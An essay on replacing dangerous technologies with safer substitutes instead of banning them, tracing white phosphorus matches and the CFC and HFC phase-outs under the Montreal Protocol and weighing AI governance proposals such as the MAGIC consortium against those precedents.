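# Substitution instead of prohibition for dangerous AI capabilities

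## What it means to replace a dangerous technology instead of banning it

Substitution means replacing a hazardous product or design with a less hazardous one that serves the same purpose. Governments have relied on it to replace refrigerants that destroy ozone, leaded petrol, reactor fuel that could be used in a bomb, and many industrial chemicals. Prohibition, by contrast, forbids a product, use or capability whether or not a replacement exists. The two often work together, since a ban on the old product frequently brings the new one into use, and people who cite the historical cases do not always make clear which they mean. In the past few years, some writers on AI governance (the rules and institutions through which governments and firms control artificial intelligence) have asked whether substitution could also work for dangerous AI, by requiring a safer design that keeps most of the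 benefit and avoids a flat ban.

The match industry went through the whole process between the 1840s and the 1920s, on a scale small enough to follow from start to finish.

### White phosphorus matches

The "strike-anywhere" match of the nineteenth century had white phosphorus in its tip. Workers dipped wooden splints into heated phosphorus paste, dried them and boxed them, breathing the vapour. After some years, the bones of the jaw could begin to die. Gums swelled, teeth fell out, pus drained through channels in the cheek, and surgeons cut away part or all of the jaw. Workers called the disease phossy jaw. Fischer, in *Hektoen International*, puts its mortality as high as 40 per cent. *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (Ward, 1926) reports that American investigators who visited 15 of the country's 16 match factories found four deaths among more than 150 cases, though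 a factory survey would tend to miss people who had already left.

Chemists had known about red phosphorus, a harmless form, since the 1840s. *Phosphor-Necrosis*, an anonymous medical note from 1865, argued that no reason remained for the law not to forbid white phosphorus. Finland banned it in 1872 and Denmark in 1874. Most match-making countries did not, partly because the replacement was worse in some ways. Red phosphorus makes the safety match, which lights only on its box. According to *Modern Sociology* (1901), a column in the British journal *The Hospital*, the white phosphorus match kept its market because people found it convenient and it stood up better to damp in hot climates.

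In 1898, Henri Sévène and Emile David Cahen developed a better replacement, a match based on phosphorus sesquisulfide. Like the old match, it struck on any rough surface, so buyers gave up very little. The London firm Bryant & May bought the patent rights in 1900 (*Chronology of the global match industry*), yet white phosphorus matches stayed legal in Britain for another ten years. Devlin (2023), in *A historical review of 'phossy jaw'*, attributes the delay mainly to concerns about trade. An 1899 newspaper warned that a ban would see exports "driven into the hands of competitors working under no restriction".

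Governments spent those decades trying to make the dangerous process safe. Ward lists limits on the phosphorus content of the paste, ventilation hoods, separate rooms, dental inspection, special clothing, rotation of workers, and mouthwash. These measures helped, but not enough. Sweden had regulated its factories since 1870 and tightened the rules in 1897, yet it still recorded 27 cases among about 1,100 phosphorus-match workers in 1901–1905 and six among 600 in 1911–1915. A Swedish law of 1900 forbade the sale of these matches but not their manufacture, so workers were still exposed. In Denmark, two hospitals had treated 11 cases in five years before the 1874 ban, and a British inquiry 25 years later could find no case since. The Danish industry was tiny (256 workers, 180 of them children), but its size alone doesn't easily explain the contrast.

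In 1906, seven European states dealt with the export problem by signing a convention at Bern that banned the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. It took effect for six of the seven on 1 January 1912, and countries joining later usually had five years before it bound them, according to the Dutch Treaty Database entry *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*. Britain joined in 1908, Sweden in 1920, Japan in 1921 and China in 1923.

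The United States never joined and took a more unusual route. Moss (1994) explains in *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* that nearly everyone with an interest in the matter supported abolition, but no state wanted to act first for fear of driving match factories across its border. The federal government had no power to regulate business within a state, but it could tax. A reform group, the American Association for Labor Legislation, drafted a bill to tax the old match out of existence at two cents per hundred matches. A box of 500 to 1,000 matches then sold for about five cents, so the tax was two to four times the price.

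A second problem was that the Diamond Match Company owned the American patent on sesquisulfide matches. A punitive tax on the old match would have left every other manufacturer dependent on a competitor. Correspondence cited by Moss suggests that Diamond shared the patent under pressure, although Ward credits the company with generosity. One reformer recalled that Diamond cooperated only after the association had documented the disease among Diamond's own workers. The company then offered licences to its rivals. When a congressional committee asked one of them why the independents had signed, the witness answered, "Through fear of impending legislation." Diamond then passed the patent to trustees, who asked President Taft to call for its abandonment. Diamond gave it up on 28 January 1911, according to the match collectors' newsletter RMS Bulletin, *The End of Poisonous Matches* (1998).

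Once the patent was no longer an obstacle, the House of Representatives passed the tax by 162 votes to 31 (Voteview), and it became law in April 1912. The law, reprinted as *White Phosphorus Matches* in a compilation of revenue law, taxed only the poisonous form of phosphorus, not its non-poisonous compounds. The tax and an import ban began on 1 July 1913, and an export ban followed a year later. Chemists soon had a quick test to tell the kinds of phosphorus apart, which made the law enforceable. American production of white phosphorus matches stopped, and the abstract of *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996) credits the combination of the tax and the availability of sesquisulfide with ending the disease.

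Phossy jaw came back in a different trade. Three American firms still put white phosphorus into small exploding toys with names like "spit devil" and "devil-on-the-walk", which the match law did not cover. Ward found cases among their workers, and deaths among children who had mistaken the toys for sweets. One manufacturer told the Bureau of Labor Statistics that his firm wanted to drop the ingredient but would not while competitors kept it, and asked for a federal ban.

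### The vocabulary, and three policies that share a name

A phase-out is a prohibition that takes effect in scheduled steps, leaving time for substitutes to spread. The 1912 American act on white phosphorus matches was a short phase-out, with almost fifteen months between signature and tax and another year before exports had to stop. In technology forcing, the law sets a requirement that current products cannot meet, so firms must develop ones that can. Congress did not do this in 1912, because the sesquisulfide match already existed. A law of the 1860s that banned white phosphorus and also required a match that would strike anywhere would have been technology forcing.

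An essential-use exemption is permission to keep using a restricted product where no adequate substitute exists. Matches for the humid tropics might have qualified for one if Britain had banned white phosphorus matches when the safety match was its only alternative. Regrettable substitution means replacing a hazardous product with one that turns out to have its own serious hazard. Ward mentions one British worker who developed phossy jaw in a sesquisulfide drying room, where phosphorus fumes appeared only when the material caught fire, but a single case of that kind does not make sesquisulfide a regrettable choice. Displacement is the movement of users from a restricted product to another source of the same function, which may be more dangerous. British exporters feared that their foreign customers would keep buying white phosphorus matches from other suppliers.

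People also use the language of substitution for three quite different policies, and the match and fireworks trades offer an example of each.

A government or a charity can fund a substitute and leave the old product legal. William Booth, the founder of the Salvation Army, tried this in 1891 with a plan for an English factory to make red phosphorus matches. British firms went on using white phosphorus until 1910. This policy works only if the substitute is cheaper or more convenient than the old product, since nothing else pushes buyers towards it, and red phosphorus matches were neither.

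A government can require the substitute by banning the old product on a schedule, as the Bern signatories did and as Congress did through a tax. Users get the same function without the hazard. The ban also protects firms that want to switch against competition from rivals that do not, which is the protection the fireworks manufacturer asked for.

A government can also ban a product that has no substitute. Louisiana prohibited the sale of phosphorus fireworks while manufacturers were still experimenting with less dangerous ingredients, and children there lost a toy. People lose much more when the banned product does something they need. Current proposals to ban superintelligence (AI that would outperform humans at nearly everything) are of this kind unless their supporters can point to another system that would do the same work.

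The boundary between substitution and prohibition is not always sharp. When Denmark imposed its ban in 1874, a substitute was available but less convenient, and the Danes accepted the inconvenience. AI policymakers will have to judge how much worse a replacement can be before requiring it amounts to prohibition.

### How the idea entered AI governance

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause serious harm, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into computer networks by itself. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Agentic AI pursues goals by choosing and taking actions over many steps, whereas non-agentic AI only answers questions or makes predictions.

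*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) states the substitution idea most directly. It starts from climate policy, where low-emission energy reduces harm because it matures early enough to displace fossil fuels, and proposes managing the order in which other technologies arrive in the same way. Governments and funders would delay or halt technologies that increase a risk and favor those that reduce it. The paper names synthetic biology and AI as promising areas for this approach, and divides risk-reducing technologies into defensive, safety and substitute technologies.

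Match factories used safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes. A fan over the dipping table was a safety technology because it made the dangerous process less harmful. Dental treatment was closer to a defensive technology, because it left the phosphorus alone and made workers harder to injure. Sesquisulfide was a substitute that eliminated the phosphorus vapour. AI has rough counterparts. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a safety measure, and better screening of DNA orders defends against whatever a model might help someone make. A substitute would be a different kind of system that did the useful work without having the dangerous capability.

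*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the paper, renamed the approach but kept its three categories. According to the paper, the approach requires that someone can foresee or identify a technology's effects and that someone can change its timing, both of which are sometimes possible. It is meant for government research funders, regulators, philanthropists and companies acting out of social responsibility. Of these, only regulators can take the old product off the market. The match trade suggests that the others would struggle alone, at least where the hazardous product is more convenient.

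In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that many people in the AI debate are too pessimistic when they assume that no one can hold back a powerful technology. He lists technologies that states or firms delayed, abandoned or never built: radiological weapons, a 10-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller proposed, nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet internet, and the majority of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. He argues that the list is probably an undercount, because people remember failures of arms control better than weapons nobody built. Observers also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

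Most of Maas's cases are not substitutions. Some projects ended because of cost, treaties or bureaucratic quarrels. Others ended because the technology looked redundant next to alternatives, which is the closest his list comes to substitution. In one of his examples, the cleaner product lost even though it was already on sale and popular. Electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then lost it, partly because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring.

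Maas also finds that past restraint was easier where a technology took a long time to build and had no profitable uses along the way, where a single institution owned it, or where the public disliked it. He finds these conditions absent or weaker in AI. The lack of profitable intermediate uses may matter most. An atomic aircraft could earn nothing until it flew, whereas AI companies sell each model while they build the next.

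*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) combines substitution and prohibition in a single plan. One international institution would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would face a moratorium on training runs above a threshold of computing power (10^24 operations is the suggested figure), and member states would make cloud-computing providers enforce it. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would carry on as before. Inside the consortium, researchers would work on designs that people can inspect and whose limits they can prove, instead of simply scaling up today's opaque models. They would first match existing capabilities safely, then expand slowly, and stop if they could not show that a system was safe.

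MAGIC cites two substitutions as precedents. Under the Montreal Protocol, the world moved from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were destroying the ozone layer, to what the paper calls "the safer HFC technology". A footnote adds leaded petrol, where restrictions helped an unleaded fuel that was at first less competitive to overtake the old one. The paper doesn't mention that both replacements had side effects. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and some of the compounds that refiners blended in place of lead caused pollution of their own. The side effects don't refute the precedents, since both changes removed a grave hazard, but a plan to replace the current kind of AI with a new kind should cover what to do if the new kind proves hazardous too.

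The paper accepts that the safer designs it proposes carry a "safety tax", meaning that they will be less capable or less commercially attractive, and that unsafe systems would win in open competition. It concedes that substantial evidence for safer architectures is lacking, and that the candidates it names cannot keep up with ordinary models given more computing power. It also acknowledges that the research could backfire, because methods for getting the same ability out of a smaller opaque model could, if leaked, make the largest models even stronger.

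The order of events differs from the precedents. Congress acted in 1912 with a finished substitute and a free patent in hand, while MAGIC would impose the moratorium at once and look for a substitute afterwards. Until it found one, the moratorium would be a ban with no substitute. The proposal's stated aim is "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship", but whether the plan achieves that depends on research whose outcome nobody knows.

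A more general objection is that AI is too unlike refrigerants or petrol for the comparison to be worth much. Critics have made the same complaint about the more familiar comparison with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear comparison and found that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance, because it supplies concepts and warnings, and because people can learn from a policy that would fail if applied to AI. One difference that critics in the review stress, that AI is a general-purpose technology, bears directly on substitution. A match has one use, so anyone could strike a sesquisulfide match and see that it worked, but a frontier model has thousands of uses, and a proposed substitute might handle most of them well and fall short on the few that customers pay the most for.

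## How chlorofluorocarbons were replaced

The MAGIC proposal cites the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a precedent for replacing today's AI with a safer kind. It is still disputed which CFC substitutes existed when governments acted, so it is unclear whether the precedent suits a plan to restrict AI first and look for a substitute afterwards.

CFCs were themselves a safer substitute. Early refrigerators used fluids that could catch fire or poison the household, and in 1928 Thomas Midgley and two colleagues at General Motors identified CFCs as a replacement that did neither. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes how the chemical company DuPont and other manufacturers then found further uses for CFCs, as propellants in spray cans, solvents for cleaning electronics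 and gases for blowing plastic foam. CFCs turned out to be a regrettable substitution, but 46 years passed before anyone discovered the hazard.

### Spray cans, 1974–1978

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland explained the danger in *Nature*. CFCs are so stable that nearly all of those ever released were still in the air. They drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts. A DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative", and the company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

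Deodorants, hairsprays and similar products then caused about half of the damage to the ozone layer, and they had obvious substitutes. Hydrocarbons, carbon dioxide or compressed air could replace CFCs as propellants, and pumps, sticks and roll-ons needed no propellant. In 1975 the consumer-goods company SC Johnson announced that it would give up CFCs and advertised the decision, and Gillette and others followed. American demand for aerosol sprays soon fell by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, a comparison of the ozone and climate treaties by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007). Most manufacturers had switched by the time federal agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978. Production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent. The new propellants were so much cheaper that Mexican manufacturers switched too.

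Most of Europe kept using CFC sprays. Andersen and colleagues point out that European manufacturers told their governments no alternative was available while selling CFC-free sprays in the United States. Britain had export earnings to protect, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers. Governments were not persuaded by the good substitute already on sale, because the firms advising them would have to pay for the switch.

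The ban hurt DuPont, which had been developing a less harmful propellant but could not get it to market in time. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997), which drew on help from DuPont officials, estimates that American producers lost about 20 per cent of the world market. They had too many factories for the remaining demand, so they could not raise the real price of CFCs for more than a decade.

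### What DuPont had, 1975–1986

CFCs were harder to replace for refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and circuit boards. DuPont began looking for alternatives in the mid-1970s and published its findings in 1980. Several compounds met its environmental criteria and had the right physical properties for some, but not all, of the existing uses. Most belonged to two families. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain chlorine but also hydrogen, so most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine. One of the HCFCs, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production, but refrigerator makers would have had to redesign their equipment to use it more widely.

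DuPont then stopped paying for the research. The National Academy of Sciences had cut its forecast of ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the new Reagan administration had little interest in regulation. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Greenpeace's hostile pamphlet *Du Pont* dates the suspension to the same time but treats it as part of a strategy of delay. The two accounts are compatible, because a company that expected no regulation had no reason to develop a product that would sell only under regulation.

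In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring, which no model had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tried. That September DuPont dropped its opposition to international limits. In a position statement, it still denied any immediate hazard but said it would be prudent to limit worldwide emissions. It added that neither customers nor regulators had given it an incentive to commercialise substitutes, and that with such an incentive it would need roughly five years to finish toxicity tests, build plants and adapt equipment.

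### The treaty and its tightening, 1987–1996

The American negotiators wanted a 95 per cent cut in CFCs, while the European Community wanted a freeze. On 16 September 1987 in Montreal, 24 countries and the European Commission settled on a 50 per cent cut by 1998, with a freeze on halons, the related bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers.

Countries could make much of the cut required by the 1987 target with methods they already had. In the United Nations Environment Programme's *Synthesis Report* (1989), technical and economic experts judged that the first half of the reduction would need only modest investment and have little or no net cost. Europe could give up CFC sprays, foam makers could change their blowing agents, and electronics firms could waste less solvent. The target therefore only partly forced industry to develop new technology.

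In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, by Glas, who ran the division that made them, gave the end of the century as the target. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* that company officials still thought replacements for refrigeration, the most important use, were at least five years away.

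The 1989 experts concluded that a cut of at least 95 per cent was feasible by 2000. They assumed that the HCFCs and HFCs then being tested would prove safe, though the final test results were at least three years away. Without waiting for the results, governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000 and to control two other ozone-depleting solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1 January 1996 and added controls on HCFCs. In 1986 DuPont had asked for a transition of 20 to 30 years, but by 1991 it was urging the American government to go faster.

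### How the rules worked

The treaty sorts chemicals into groups and limits each group's total ozone damage instead of its total weight. A chemical's ozone depletion potential (ODP) is the ozone loss that a tonne of it causes over its whole time in the atmosphere, divided by the loss from a tonne of CFC-11. A country multiplies each chemical's tonnage by its ODP and adds up the results for the group. The figures below for CFCs, halons and HFCs come from UNEP's 1989 report, and those for HCFCs come from the treaty's official list, UNEP's *Annex C*.

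| Chemical | ODP | What 100 tonnes count as |
|---|---|---|
| Halon 1301 (fire extinguishers) | 10 | 1,000 |
| CFC-11 (foam) | 1.0 | 100 |
| CFC-12 (refrigeration) | 1.0 | 100 |
| CFC-113 (electronics cleaning) | 0.8 | 80 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 5.5 |
| HCFC-123 | 0.02 | 2 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 0 |

A country could choose which chemicals to cut within a group. It could keep some CFC-113 for electronics if it gave up enough CFC-12. It could not offset halons against CFCs, because they were in different groups.

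The weighting explains much of the appeal of HCFCs. A firm that replaced 100 tonnes of CFC-12 with 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, which was already on sale, cut its weighted total from 100 to 5.5. Until 1992 even the 5.5 did not count, because the 1987 treaty left HCFCs out. Governments then set a generous cap. The consolidated text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) set each rich country's HCFC allowance from 1996 at its 1989 HCFC use plus 2.8 per cent of its 1989 CFC use, both weighted by ODP. For a country that had used 10,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs, the 2.8 per cent came to 280 weighted tonnes. Divided by 0.055, that is about 5,090 actual tonnes of HCFC-22, enough to replace roughly half of the country's old CFC tonnage.

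There was a good argument for treating HCFCs generously. The 1989 experts calculated that each further year of CFC emissions at the rates of the time would add about five years to the time needed to bring atmospheric chlorine back to a safe level. HCFCs leave the air much sooner than CFCs, so adopting an imperfect replacement immediately could do less harm than waiting several years for a perfect one. DuPont made a similar case to Congress and planned to meet up to 40 per cent of CFC demand with HCFCs. Environmental groups wanted HCFCs banned, and in 1990 Congress partly sided with them by legislating an eventual ban on HCFC-22. The treaty parties later set their own schedule, under which rich countries phased out HCFCs in 2020 apart from a small allowance, mostly for servicing old equipment.

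Ozone depletion potential (ODP) measures only damage to the ozone layer, so HFCs scored zero although they warm the climate. The treaty did not limit them until the Kigali Amendment of 2016. A chemical with a low ODP per tonne can also do substantial damage if people use enough of it. Methyl chloroform has an ODP of only 0.10 to 0.16, yet experts found in 1989 that it was then contributing about as much to ozone loss as CFC-11.

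Trade rules addressed the fear of losing business to a country that did not join, which had held up the match ban. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export to them. Members also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-members. Non-members that could show they were keeping to the limits were exempt. A country outside the treaty therefore risked losing both its suppliers and its customers, and it had few alternatives because, by one count, only about 15 manufacturers in the world made these chemicals.

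India and China objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had released more than 90 per cent of the CFCs. The treaty gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a ten-year delay, and in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching. Contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023, according to *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), a case study by the Stimson Center, an American think tank. Andersen and colleagues complain that the fund paid only for compliance, so it turned down countries that wanted to move faster than their deadline.

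Expert panels reviewed the limits at least every four years. For the first technology review in 1989, the co-chairs, Stephen Andersen of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Canadian Victor Buxton, recruited members themselves instead of taking governments' nominees. They looked for engineers from companies and armed forces that had already promised to give up CFCs, and excluded experts from CFC manufacturers. Those engineers knew which alternatives worked because they were installing them, but some favoured particular products. Andersen himself concedes that the foam committee over-promoted fluorocarbons and that the refrigeration committee was sometimes biased against hydrocarbons.

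The treaty allowed essential-use exemptions, such as for some medical sprays, but only where the parties jointly agreed that a use was essential. No manufacturer or government could grant an exemption on its own.

### Which came first, the rule or the substitute?

One explanation of the treaty's success is that DuPont already had substitutes to sell. Maxwell and Briscoe make this case most carefully. CFC-11 and CFC-12 earned DuPont little by the mid-1980s. The substitutes were complex to make, few rivals could make them, and DuPont expected them to sell at five to ten times the old price. DuPont lacked only a market of customers willing to pay that much, which only governments could create. European producers drew the same conclusion at the time and suspected DuPont of a secret breakthrough. Sunstein also links industry's change of position in 1986 to progress on substitutes, but says the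 reasons remain unclear.

Andersen and the policy scholar Edward Parson, author of the 2003 history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, argue that the binding limits were the main reason companies developed substitutes. The dates mostly support them. DuPont had given up its research on substitutes around 1980. In 1986 it told the public that it needed five years to develop them, and it repeated that estimate in 1988, after the treaty was signed. DuPont wanted a slow timetable and so had a motive to exaggerate, which makes its later conduct better evidence than its estimates. Its researchers had filed 20 patents for HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989, and it sold its first blends in 1991, according to *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*, a profile of one of the chemists published by the trade paper ACHR News. The delay suggests that DuPont did not have a finished product in 1986.

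Other firms acted because they expected the rules to tighten. Car makers jointly announced that they would adopt HFC-134a for air conditioning before regulators had approved it or anyone had built a factory to make it. That gave chemical companies the confidence to invest well before the treaty required them to.

Halons are the clearest case of a rule made before chemists had found an equal substitute. In 1989 no chemical could match them. Most of the experts thought a phase-out was possible by 2005, and some thought it was too early to set any schedule. The parties nevertheless ended production in rich countries at the start of 1994, two years before CFCs. According to Andersen, they could do so because 90 per cent of emissions came from testing systems and training with them, which fire services could stop, and because water sprinklers were good enough for most electronics. Because production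 ended so quickly, large stocks of halon remained, and airlines saw no reason to look for an alternative while the stocks lasted.

In 1986 DuPont had a published list of promising compounds but no finished products for most uses. The list made the limits look achievable, and the limits gave companies a reason to finish the work. DuPont stood to gain from the limits, but it had less ready than the DuPont explanation implies. CFCs are still a weaker precedent for MAGIC than its supporters suggest, because in 1987 chemists already knew which compounds would cool a refrigerator, and the open questions were toxicity, cost and engineering. MAGIC's supporters concede that the safer designs they have in mind cannot yet keep up with ordinary AI models.

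Another explanation, from the economist Scott Barrett and from Sunstein, does not involve DuPont. They argue that the United States would have gained from the cuts even if no other country had joined. They cite an EPA estimate from the time, in 1985 dollars, that carrying out the protocol alone would cost the United States $21 billion and bring $1,373 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If every country joined, the cost would be the same and the benefits would be $3,575 billion. On those figures, the United States had no incentive to leave the cuts to others, which is the usual obstacle to environmental treaties.

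The same estimate shows why America still wanted a treaty. By 2050 the ozone layer would have shrunk by 15.7 per cent with no controls, 10.4 per cent if America acted alone and 1.9 per cent under the treaty. By 2100 the losses would have been 50, 49 and 1.2 per cent. Acting alone would have delayed the loss but barely reduced it by 2100, because other countries' emissions would have grown.

The figures are open to question because they depend on projections of cancer deaths up to 2165, and Sunstein allows that the EPA may have had an interest in a favourable result. Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 reprint of *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable. A commentator on the law blog Volokh objected, in *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, that national totals are a poor guide to what governments do, and the European aerosol makers of the 1970s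 are a fair example. However, a White House study with a similar conclusion helped settle the argument inside the Reagan administration, so the perceived gain mattered whether or not the numbers were right. The $21 billion was also in effect a forecast of what substitutes would cost, so it would have been different if the EPA had expected CFCs to be irreplaceable.

### Replacing the process instead of the chemical

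Most CFC use did not move to a new fluorocarbon. By 2017, according to Andersen and colleagues, about 15 per cent of the applications that once used ozone-depleting substances had switched to HFCs. The other 85 per cent had gone to different technologies, to better containment of the gas, or to doing without. The 85 per cent therefore includes products that people stopped buying. Still, the 1989 experts had forecast 60 per cent for product and process substitutes, so the shift seems to have gone further than they expected.

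DuPont hoped to sell electronics manufacturers a replacement for CFC-113, which they used to wash soldering residue off circuit boards. Instead, AT&T developed a water-based wash that cleaned just as well, and other firms found ways to solder that left nothing to wash off, partly inspired by Ford engineers in São Paulo who had made a less corrosive soldering flux from local plants. One environmental manager told Maxwell and Briscoe that the industry had not waited for DuPont because "the writing was on the wall." The companies that used CFCs knew what they used them for, and sometimes saw that the step was unnecessary. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

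Big buyers also spread the change abroad. In Thailand, multinational firms used 80 to 90 per cent of the ozone-depleting solvents, and they agreed to stop using them there within a year of stopping at home.

### Cheating on CFC-11

The ban on CFC production reached developing countries in 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which should have been falling steadily, had risen after 2012. Measurements downwind showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced it to illegal production and use there. Foam makers had a motive to use CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

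The treaty's reporting system missed this cheating because governments report their own production each year, and hidden factories do not appear in the figures. Scientists detected it because CFC-11 stays in the air for about 55 years and monitoring stations can measure it far from its source. China then acted against some of the producers and emissions fell again, but the investigators told governments in 2022 that oversight was still too weak worldwide, according to the Stimson Center.

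## Hydrofluorocarbons: the replacement that warmed the climate

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) were accepted as safe because they contain no chlorine, and for almost 30 years the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, let countries use as much of them as they liked. Their effect on the climate was known early, unlike the hazard of CFCs. In 1997 governments listed HFCs in the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to make rich countries cut greenhouse gases, but the Montreal Protocol drove people to buy them.

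According to the treaty's own figures, hydrofluorocarbons were not worse than the CFCs they replaced.

### What each replacement did to the climate

The global warming potential (GWP) of a gas compares it with carbon dioxide, tonne for tonne:

GWP = heat trapped over 100 years by one tonne of the gas ÷ heat trapped over 100 years by one tonne of carbon dioxide

The values below come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which governments agreed to in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016.

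| Gas | Main role | GWP |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Old refrigerant | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | Transitional refrigerant | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a | Car air conditioning, refrigerators | 1,430 |
| HFC-32 | Ingredient of refrigerant blends | 675 |
| HFC-125 | Ingredient of refrigerant blends | 3,500 |
| HFC-143a | Ingredient of refrigerant blends | 4,470 |
| HFC-23 | Unwanted by-product | 14,800 |

A tonne of CFC-12 that leaks from a refrigerator warms the climate as much as 10,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A tonne of HFC-134a warms it as much as 1,430 tonnes, which is 87 per cent less. HFC-134a would therefore cause more warming than the CFC-12 it replaced only if people came to use more than 7.6 times as much of it. This comparison leaves out the electricity that cooling equipment uses, which causes more of the sector's emissions than the refrigerant does, so a replacement that made refrigerators less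 efficient could lose some of the gain.

Replacing CFCs with HFCs was a large gain for the climate, but replacing hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the transitional substitutes, with HFCs was a modest loss. Air conditioners that ran on HCFC-22 mostly moved to R-410A, a blend of half HFC-32 and half HFC-125. Its GWP is the average of the two, about 2,090, which is 15 per cent higher than that of HCFC-22. Supermarket freezers often moved to R-404A, whose GWP of about 3,920 is more than double that of HCFC-22. *The large contribution of projected HFC emissions to future climate forcing* (Velders, Fahey and colleagues, 2009) sets out the usual pattern of replacement in rich countries. If the mix of HCFCs that developing countries used were replaced in the same way, its average GWP would rise from about 1,500 to about 1,860 under the treaty's values, counting as zero the 23 per cent of demand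 that left fluorocarbons altogether.

These figures depend on the choice of a 100-year horizon. Most HFCs leave the air within decades while much carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so a shorter horizon makes HFCs look worse. Velders and colleagues found that their projection for 2050 roughly doubled with a 20-year horizon and fell by two-thirds with a 500-year one.

### The growth forecasts

HFCs became a climate problem because of the expected growth in air conditioning. In 2009 Velders and colleagues projected HFC use to 2050, assuming that governments passed no new rules. They expected demand in developing countries to rise with national income, and buyers there to choose the same replacements as buyers in rich countries had. They cited Chinese cities, where the share of households with a room air conditioner rose from almost nothing in 1992 to about 30 per cent in 2004. The five scientists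 included Mack McFarland of DuPont, which sold HFCs, and Stephen Andersen of the EPA, who had helped to run the treaty's technology reviews.

They projected that the world would use 2.3 to 3.5 times as many tonnes of HFCs in 2050 as it used of CFCs and HCFCs combined at their peak in 1989. HFC emissions in 2050 would be equivalent to 5.5 to 8.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 9 to 19 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions if governments did nothing about climate change. If governments held atmospheric carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million, the figure would be 28 to 45 per cent.

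The tonnage is well below 7.6 times the old level, so even this future was probably better for the climate than one with continued CFC use. But by 2009 the relevant comparison was with refrigerants that hardly warm the climate.

Such forecasts are sensitive to what people buy. If more users had dropped fluorocarbons altogether, as the electronics industry did with CFC-113, emissions would have been lower. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note, projects that emissions without the amendment would be 4.26 billion tonnes in 2050, which is below the 2009 range but still almost three times the 2020 level.

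### HFC-23 and the credits that rewarded making it

HFC-23 is mostly a by-product of making HCFC-22 rather than a substitute. Factories add fluorine to chloroform, and a few per cent of the product takes up an extra fluorine atom and becomes HFC-23. Most plants in developing countries used to vent it into the air.

The Kyoto Protocol offered factories money to stop releasing HFC-23. Under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a project in a developing country could earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the air, and sell the credits to polluters in rich countries. Burning one tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, the gas's GWP as scientists estimated it in the 1990s (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016, *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*). Nineteen projects collected 540 million credits between 2006 and 2015.

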